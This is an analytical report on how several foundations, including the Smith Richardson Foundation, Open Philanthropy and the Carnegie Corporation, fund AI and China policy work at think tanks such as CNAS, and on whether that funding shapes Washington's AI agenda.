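The funders' grants overlap at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), for example. CNAS lists the Smith Richardson Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the Carnegie Corporation in its top band of donors, those who gave $500,000 or more, for the year to September 2024. Amazon, Microsoft, Northrop Grumman and a Pentagon agency are in the same band. Hewlett and MacArthur do not appear on the list, though MacArthur had given to CNAS a few years earlier. The sums differ, according to the tax filings in Grantable's *Center for a New American Security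 Inc*.

| Funder | Recorded payments to CNAS, 2020–2024 | Paid in 2024 | Stated purpose in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $3,452,529 | $1,918,660 | AI policy and governance |
| Smith Richardson Foundation | $2,122,946 | $655,652 | General operating support |
| Carnegie Corporation | $1,213,000 | $617,500 | US-China technology competition; US-China economic relations and quantum strategy |
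| MacArthur | $875,000 | None | None |

Good Ventures, which pays for the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends, gave CNAS about three times as much as the Smith Richardson Foundation did in 2024. In July 2022 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a three-year grant for CNAS's work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy reported the amount as $4,816,710, but Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* lists $5,149,398 and notes a change in April 2024. Grantable's filings include only $3.45 million from Good Ventures, so at least one payment seems to be missing and the five-year total for Good Ventures is probably too low.

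Good Ventures also lists a newer grant to CNAS of $8,324,325 over three years, which raises its average from $1.7 million a year to $2.8 million. The Smith Richardson Foundation's payments to CNAS rose from $500,315 in 2015 to $655,652 in 2024, roughly in line with inflation. Its tax return doesn't show whether any of that money funded work on AI.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York's grants are much easier to follow. Its grant listing *Center for a New American Security* shows grants to that think tank for a project on AI and international security in 2018, and for Track II dialogues in 2021 and 2023. Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from rival states, meant to inform official talks. The 2021 grant was for drafting agreements that governments could adopt, including one on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. The 2023 grant funded talks among American,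 European, Russian and Chinese experts on military AI.

In 2024 the Carnegie Corporation gave CNAS $850,000 for a project on "U.S.-China competition in emerging technologies". Part of the project looks at how to limit the effects of Chinese breakthroughs in quantum technology, which fits the title's emphasis on competition. But the grant also continues the Track II talks with China and Russia, where the experts are writing a shared glossary for discussing AI and nuclear stability.

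Open Philanthropy funded similar talks at CNAS on a smaller scale. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security Risks from Militarized AI* describes an 18-month grant of $101,187 for a group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for confidence-building measures, which are steps that make states less likely to misread each other and go to war.

Under its new name, the same funder has also paid for a much more hawkish report. In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler (2026), a CNAS fellow who used to work on AI policy at the State Department, argues that Chinese AI is already a serious threat to US national security. He assesses the models of seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. He is concerned about their use in cyberattacks, surveillance and propaganda, their possible use in developing biological weapons, and foreign dependence on Chinese technology.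 The Chinese state could use the models directly. It could also gain from their spread abroad, because cheap, freely downloadable models would carry their security flaws and the party's ideology into other countries' systems. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models.

Remler objects to talk of an "AI race". He argues that a Chinese model that can carry out a cyberattack on its own endangers the United States even if an American model is better. He thinks rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He would rather ask whether a model has crossed a particular threshold of dangerous capability.

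His six recommendations mostly involve gathering and sharing information, and none is a new export control or sanction. The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release, report on China's AI industry twice a year, and set security testing practices for cloud companies. The Energy Department would run classified tests, the government's cybersecurity agency would issue warnings, and the State Department would meet allies every month.

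### Different frames, or different emphasis?

*Red Lines* draws on both frames. Measuring a model against a fixed threshold fits the risk frame, in which a dangerous capability is dangerous whoever has it. But Remler thinks the worst risks come from China's political system, so the same model would worry him less in American hands. He criticizes the Western AI community for a "fixation on U.S. frontier systems" that exaggerates the danger of American technology. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of research on those systems, so it paid for a criticism of its own field. Its funding doesn't imply that it agrees with Remler, because CNAS accepts contributions only on the written condition that it keeps full control of the content.

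At CNAS, the funders seem to share a concern with China and differ mainly in emphasis. Coefficient Giving has paid for both a warning about Chinese AI and talks with Chinese experts there, and the Carnegie Corporation has funded work on both competition and dialogue through a single grant. Hewlett's grant to Hoover fits the same pattern.

But CNAS is a national security think tank, and almost any funder that pays it for work on AI will get work on China. A funder's whole budget is a better guide to how it sees AI. Coefficient Giving's largest AI grants are for technical safety, and the yearly average of its newer grant to CNAS is less than 1% of what it committed to AI in 2025. CNAS receives almost 3% of the Smith Richardson Foundation's giving on all subjects. MacArthur is mostly interested in work, education and democracy, and the Carnegie Corporation in nuclear war. These funders see AI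 differently from the Smith Richardson Foundation, and their grants probably overlap with its own because few Washington think tanks do this kind of research. Hewlett is the exception, since it and the Smith Richardson Foundation both cover disruptive technology and rivalry between great powers, and differ mainly in emphasis.

Other think tanks have similar combinations of donors. The Atlantic Council (2026) lists Coefficient Giving among donors of $1 million or more and the Smith Richardson Foundation in the next band down. CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* lists the Smith Richardson Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and Hewlett at $250,000 and up. Neither list shows which projects a donor funded, and funders can support the same think tank without all being interested in AI. For example, a consortium led by the Carnegie Corporation has backed a CNAS project on preventing Russia from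 exploiting a war elsewhere. The project is about nuclear risk, and its title doesn't mention AI.

Each funder also supports work that the Smith Richardson Foundation is not known to have paid for. Coefficient Giving is the only one of the five with a large programme of technical safety research. Talks with Chinese experts on military AI depend more on the Carnegie Corporation, although Open Philanthropy's small grant shows that a funder concerned with AI's risks can support them too. Hewlett supports "Tech Track II" at Hoover, a dialogue among American officials, technology executives and academics, not with a rival state. MacArthur and its partners pay for work on labour and civil rights, which the other security funders mostly do not fund.

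The Smith Richardson Foundation's known AI projects specialize in measuring how well China innovates. The other funders' closest match is a 2022 Carnegie Corporation grant to CNAS, part of which paid for a study of China's quantum research and its military uses.

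## Whether funders shape the AI policy agenda

Nobody seems to have publicly criticised or praised the Smith Richardson Foundation's AI grants by name. Militarist Monitor comes closest, with a profile that calls the foundation "a major financier of neoconservatism" and points to hawks on its 2015 board, such as the former CIA director James Woolsey, but doesn't mention AI. Critics have said much more about military money in think tanks, the idea of an AI race with China, and funders who worry about catastrophic risk, though only some of that criticism applies to the foundation.

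### Military money in think tanks

Critics of security funding focus mostly on arms makers and governments. The Intercept (2021) reported that CSIS had received part of a $769 million Pentagon contract with the company Alion Science, and counted CSIS among the hawkish think tanks that routinely argue for higher military spending. Stimpson and Zhang (2020), in *Want to Know Who Influences US Foreign Policy?*, accuse arms makers and foreign governments of paying for a consensus that relies on weapons and war. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, told The Signal that foreign governments gave American think tanks more than $100 million from 2019 through 2023.

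The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025) puts direct US government funding of think tanks since 2019 at $1.49 billion or more. RAND received $1.4 billion of that, leaving about $90 million for all the others. The Smith Richardson Foundation gave away roughly $117 million from 2020 to 2024, which makes it a substantial donor by comparison, though much of its money went to universities and other groups.

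The institute worries mainly about self-censorship and "perspective filtering", in which only some views get a hearing. Both can happen without a donor asking for anything, so the written promises of editorial independence that many think tanks have don't fully address the criticism.

But it is hard to show that this happens. Another study, the Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, states its main finding in its title. Contractors may give to think tanks that already agree with them, and large, well-known think tanks attract both donors and reporters. The study is evidence about whose experts the public hears, but much weaker evidence that money changed those experts' views.

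Kathleen Hicks, who then ran the international security programme at CSIS, gave the best reply. She said there was "a lot more nuance and difference in viewpoints" among foreign policy experts than the critics acknowledge (Gage, 2019, *The Koch Foundation Is Trying to Reshape Foreign Policy. With Liberal Allies*). The Smith Richardson Foundation has no weapons to sell, and its record supports her, since its known AI studies mostly express doubt that the United States can hold China back.

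The foundation has even funded work by a critic of American wars. Matthew Evangelista, a Cornell political scientist, recalls in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States* (2025) that it gave him money for a book on Russia's wars in Chechnya. The programme officer, Nadia Schadlow, asked him not to acknowledge the money, which he suggests might count as "a kind of secret research funding". The book came out in 2002, ten years after Randolph Richardson stopped being president, so the rule against acknowledgements outlasted his presidency. Because of that rule, some of the foundation's older security work may be impossible to identify.

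### The argument over an AI race

Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, thinks the United States has misunderstood what China is doing. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025), he contrasts a few American companies pursuing superintelligence with hundreds of small and medium-sized Chinese companies trying to make useful products soon, especially in robotics. Some people in China are interested in general AI, but he reports that it doesn't drive Communist Party policy.

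He also thinks the race story does harm by making cooperation with China unacceptable to many people in American industry and government, and by helping technology companies avoid regulation. He notes that the United States has restricted China's access to technology since 1989 and that China has kept advancing. He expects an unrestrained economic contest to raise the risk of war.

Kulacki's account of Chinese priorities comes largely from one unnamed Chinese academic at a meeting that his own organisation co-hosted. He also concludes that the restrictions failed to slow Chinese technology, but he weakens that conclusion by conceding that nobody can know how the technology would have developed without them.

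The best reply to Kulacki is that two countries can be rivals without wanting the same thing. Useful robots and drones have military value whether or not their makers believe in superintelligence, and ordinary Chinese AI companies already win military contracts. Before the 2024 election, Schadlow wrote in the Hudson Institute's *Four Geopolitical Disruptions and How to Exploit Them* that she expected China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to seek an advantage from AI. She also cited warnings from AI developers that the technology could end in catastrophe. Such rivalry justifies taking China seriously, but not refusing to talk to Chinese experts about safety.

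Some critics object to the wider idea of great-power competition. Defense Priorities' *Great power competition as an anachronism* (2024) describes it as largely zero-sum thinking in which the United States must constantly confront China and Russia. As an example of its reach, the paper cites the general commanding US forces in Africa, who brought up both countries when he described his mission to Congress in January 2020.

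Kulacki blames technology executives and their allies in government for the race story. He doesn't mention foundations.

### Open Philanthropy's network in Washington

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has faced much more direct criticism. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It funded them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped create, and provided nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and, in 2023, more than $15 million to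 RAND.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. She also worried that a proposal to make developers of advanced AI obtain a government licence would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

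Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon neither screened applicants for their views on long-term risk nor directed them to particular offices. Levine's argument holds for a licence that only the largest developers need, but a costly licence that every developer needs would favour the largest.

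Zwetsloot's reply is harder to accept in full, because Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. It also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

Politico documented access far better than results. A House committee said its Horizon fellow worked on the committee's own priorities, including American competitiveness. By December 2025, according to Kulacki, the Trump administration was aggressively opposing AI regulation, even by the states. Open Philanthropy had fellows in relevant offices and far more money for AI policy than the Smith Richardson Foundation, but federal policy still moved away from the rules that Open Philanthropy's critics had expected it to win.

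Its influence could still come later. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service.

By 2026 some of the criticism of AI money was coming from the right, much of it aimed at the companies. In August, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection* (2026) urged Republicans to be suspicious when OpenAI and Anthropic executives warned about cheap Chinese models. It accepts that China is a real challenge but treats the warnings partly as a request for protection from competitors. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which is not a neutral source, alleges that foreign state media, nonprofit networks and undisclosed donors are behind a campaign against American AI.

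### From the foundation to the White House

The Smith Richardson Foundation's strongest known link to national policy is Schadlow. She was on its staff by 2002, and in 2015 she was senior program officer for international security and foreign policy. In March 2017 she joined the National Security Council under H.R. McMaster, a longtime colleague, and became the main author of the National Security Strategy that the White House published that December. She was deputy national security adviser from January to April 2018. The Mershon Center, a security research centre at Ohio State University, describes the strategy as the first since the Cold War to make the return of great-power rivalry central. The strategy also assessed the effect of "disruptive technologies" on American security, according to MITRE, a research organisation Schadlow later joined.

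Schadlow had argued for years that the United States should compete with rival states. In January 2017 she wrote that American diplomats and aid agencies lacked the mindset to compete with China, Russia and Iran for political influence (Schadlow, 2017, *Welcome to the Competition*). She traced some of these ideas to an article she published in 2013 while working at the foundation. The 2017 essay discusses China's development bank and infrastructure programme, but not AI.

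This doesn't mean the foundation shared her view. A biography at FPRI, a foreign policy think tank in Philadelphia, lists the groups of grants she helped create, which covered how the military stabilises countries after a war, moderates in Muslim-majority countries, Islamist radicalisation, and foreign aid. None is about China or AI. Her idea of competition probably owed more to this work than to any study of technology, because the 2017 essay is largely about aid, local powerbrokers and political influence. The Mershon Center says her work at the foundation was meant to improve American "strategic competitiveness", but it wrote this after the strategy had made her known for the subject.

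In Statecraft's *How the National Security Strategy Gets Made*, Schadlow described how she wrote the strategy. She held about 12 significant meetings with the State Department, the Pentagon, the Treasury and other agencies, and asked participants for papers of two or three pages. She set the agenda and sometimes circulated drafts as PDFs so that other officials could not easily rewrite her sentences. She thinks that whoever presents the first draft has an advantage, because everyone else has to respond to it.

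So she had real power over the wording. But when her interviewer remarked that singling out China was striking, she answered, "That was President Trump", and said he was already describing the problem that way. She has some reason to play down her role, but Trump had campaigned against China's trade practices before she joined his staff. The foundation gave her a salary, years to develop her ideas and contact with many scholars. McMaster might have hired her without any of that, and another author would also have had to satisfy Trump.

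Her later career makes it even harder to credit one funder for any influence she may now have on AI policy. After leaving government she joined the Hudson Institute, which the foundation has funded, and became a fellow at Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation.

### Do funders change findings or choose researchers?

In 1981 Leslie Lenkowsky, then the foundation's research director, compared its work to fertiliser. "We don't create ideas, we nurture them", he said, as quoted by Militarist Monitor. On this account, the foundation finds people who already hold a view and helps them advance it. Such funding would leave each study's findings honest but still change which arguments policymakers in Washington hear most often.

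Evangelista gives a clear example of a funder changing a research question, though the funder was MacArthur, not Smith Richardson. In 2015 the scholars Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher asked MacArthur for money to continue a project on nuclear disarmament that they had started with a Carnegie Corporation grant. MacArthur's staff told them to change the subject to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers". Low numbers still means some weapons, so the grant ruled out the scholars' original goal before research began.

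He also gives an example of research that went against its funder's interests. The Pentagon paid Jason Lyall to study airstrikes in Afghanistan and Iraq, and he found that they were associated with more frequent and deadlier insurgent attacks nearby. After one talk, some of his listeners still saw a use for the finding, because such predictable attacks would make insurgents easier to target. They offered him newer data if he would help, and he declined.

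Funders may shape the agenda more through the careers they support than through any single grant. Trita Parsi, a co-founder of the Quincy Institute, told Gage that people who favour military restraint soon face a choice in Washington: support policies they disagree with, or go back to a university. Parsi was promoting a new think tank meant to solve this problem, so he had a reason to exaggerate it. But if he is even partly right, funders can narrow a debate without changing anyone's mind, by deciding which views people can build a career on.

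### What else could explain the focus on China

The known AI grants came too late to have created the competition frame.

| Date | Event | The foundation's known part |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Peter Richardson writes that new technologies have opened new areas of competition among states | His own letter as president |
| 2013 | Schadlow publishes her article on competition | Her employer |
| July 2017 | China publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | None |
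| December 2017 | The White House publishes the National Security Strategy | Former employer of the main author |
| 2019 | CSIS publishes Crumpler's study of Chinese AI | One of six backers |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China | None known |
| 2024 | ITIF publishes its study of Chinese AI | Funder, amount unknown |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model | None |

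The first two rows are the best evidence that the foundation was early. By 2000, it had also sponsored a RAND study of how the United States might defend Taiwan against a Chinese attack, so its interest in rivalry with China is much older than the 2017 strategy. Its known interest in Chinese AI is more recent, though the tax returns reveal so little that an earlier AI grant could still turn up. By November 2020, when most of the known AI studies were still to come, Stimpson and Zhang were complaining that Washington already took great-power competition for granted.

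Eric Schmidt had a more direct effect on how officials thought about AI. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president. In an interim report in November 2019, he wrote that AI "cannot be separated from the emerging strategic competition with China". Quartz, which quotes the passage, also reported a watchdog's finding that Schmidt's private foundation had invested $17 million that year in a fund linked to Chinese AI companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following Schmidt's "playbook" of placing people around Washington.

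Funders that aren't conservative also support work framed around great-power competition. The Hewlett Foundation has given general operating support to the Marathon Initiative, a think tank that develops strategies for such competition. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *The Marathon Initiative*, the think tank's proposed work would explain why Americans should support such a strategy over the long term. AI companies also fund policy research. In August 2026, OpenAI gave grants to groups including the American Enterprise Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative for work on AI's economic and social effects (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*).

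DeepSeek's release of R1 would have drawn Washington's attention to Chinese AI even if no foundation had studied the subject. R1 performed close to the best American models, and DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model cheaply. ITIF had warned months earlier that China was catching up, so the foundation can reasonably claim to have paid for a timely study. It is unknown whether reading the study changed how officials reacted.

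There is still a good argument that a small funder could matter. Gage points out that a few people near the president make much of American foreign policy, and that many of them attended the same schools. In the late 1990s a small neoconservative group, the Project for the New American Century, called for American global leadership, and within a few years its ideas framed the response to the September 11 attacks. One of the group's directors, Devon Gaffney Cross, had been the Smith Richardson Foundation's research director in the 1980s. But those ideas would not have been so useful to the White House without the attacks.

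### Koch money and the case for restraint

Funders on the right disagree about foreign policy. The Charles Koch Foundation wants a smaller state and sees war as a major cause of government growth. According to Gage, it committed more than $25 million to foreign policy work between 2015 and September 2019. That is about $5 million a year, close to what the Smith Richardson Foundation paid its six leading security-minded think tanks in 2024.

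The Koch money included $3.7 million for a programme at Harvard and MIT and $460,000 for the Quincy Institute, about a quarter of the institute's start-up budget. The institute also received money from the liberal donor George Soros. It publishes research on think-tank money, but its own donors want to change foreign policy.

William Ruger, who led the Koch effort, told Gage that he wanted to build a "restraint counterelite". In November 2017 Ruger called for more humility in the use of military power and blamed past policy for failures in Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan (Ruger, 2017, *With U.S. Strategy on the Rocks, We Are Supporting Fresh Perspectives*). A month later the White House published Schadlow's strategy. This was hardly a fair test of the Koch programme's influence, because the programme was two years old and Parsi expected to need five or ten years to train people for government.

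The 2025 strategy from Trump's second term is more informative. In it, his administration dropped the term "strategic competitor" for China. A Koch official might call that a success for restraint, just as an admirer of the Smith Richardson Foundation might credit the foundation with the 2017 wording. Schadlow told Statecraft that Trump wanted to leave room for negotiation, and she pointed out that strong language on Taiwan and Chinese trade practices remained. The same president approved both documents, so his changing aims explain the difference better than either foundation's grants.

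### Records that could settle the question

Even a funder with a clear goal and a formal evaluation can struggle to measure its influence. MacArthur spent $100 million on nuclear risks between 2015 and 2020. Its evaluation, which Evangelista quotes, found that there was "not a clear line of sight" to the results MacArthur wanted, and concluded that the international system for controlling nuclear weapons had become considerably weaker. The grants may still have helped, since things might have been worse without them.

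The Smith Richardson Foundation could start by publishing the title, amount, dates and agreement for every AI grant. The Koch Foundation began to emphasise transparency after students at George Mason University exposed agreements that gave it a say in academic affairs, and some of its grant agreements are now public. The Quincy Institute has built a public database of think-tank funding and a scale that rates transparency, which its researcher Nick Cleveland-Stout discussed with Hartmann in *A Conversation with the Quincy Institute’s Nick Cleveland-Stout (Part 1 of 2)*. The institute also wants Congress to require more disclosure from nonprofits that try to influence policy.

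A list of the foundation's grants would not show what would have happened without them. Researchers would also need the rejected proposals, so that they could compare projects the board narrowly approved with projects it narrowly declined. The foundation's choices made little difference to what people studied if most of the declined projects found other money and were published anyway, and a large difference if most were abandoned. Earlier and later drafts of the approved proposals would show how often the staff changed the research questions.

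Tracing a study's influence on policy would require government records. Hearing transcripts and committee reports sometimes cite the research behind a proposal, but national security strategies rarely do. For the 2017 strategy, the useful records would be the successive drafts and the short papers that agencies brought to Schadlow's meetings. A passage added to a draft soon after an official circulated a foundation-funded study would be good evidence of influence, especially if the official remembered using the study.

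In 2023, Politico found part of such a trail in an email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, who wrote that he had shared a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff. RAND confirmed the email but said that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on its recommendations. Even this specific evidence does not show that the plan changed a bill. No comparable document has surfaced for the Smith Richardson Foundation's AI studies.
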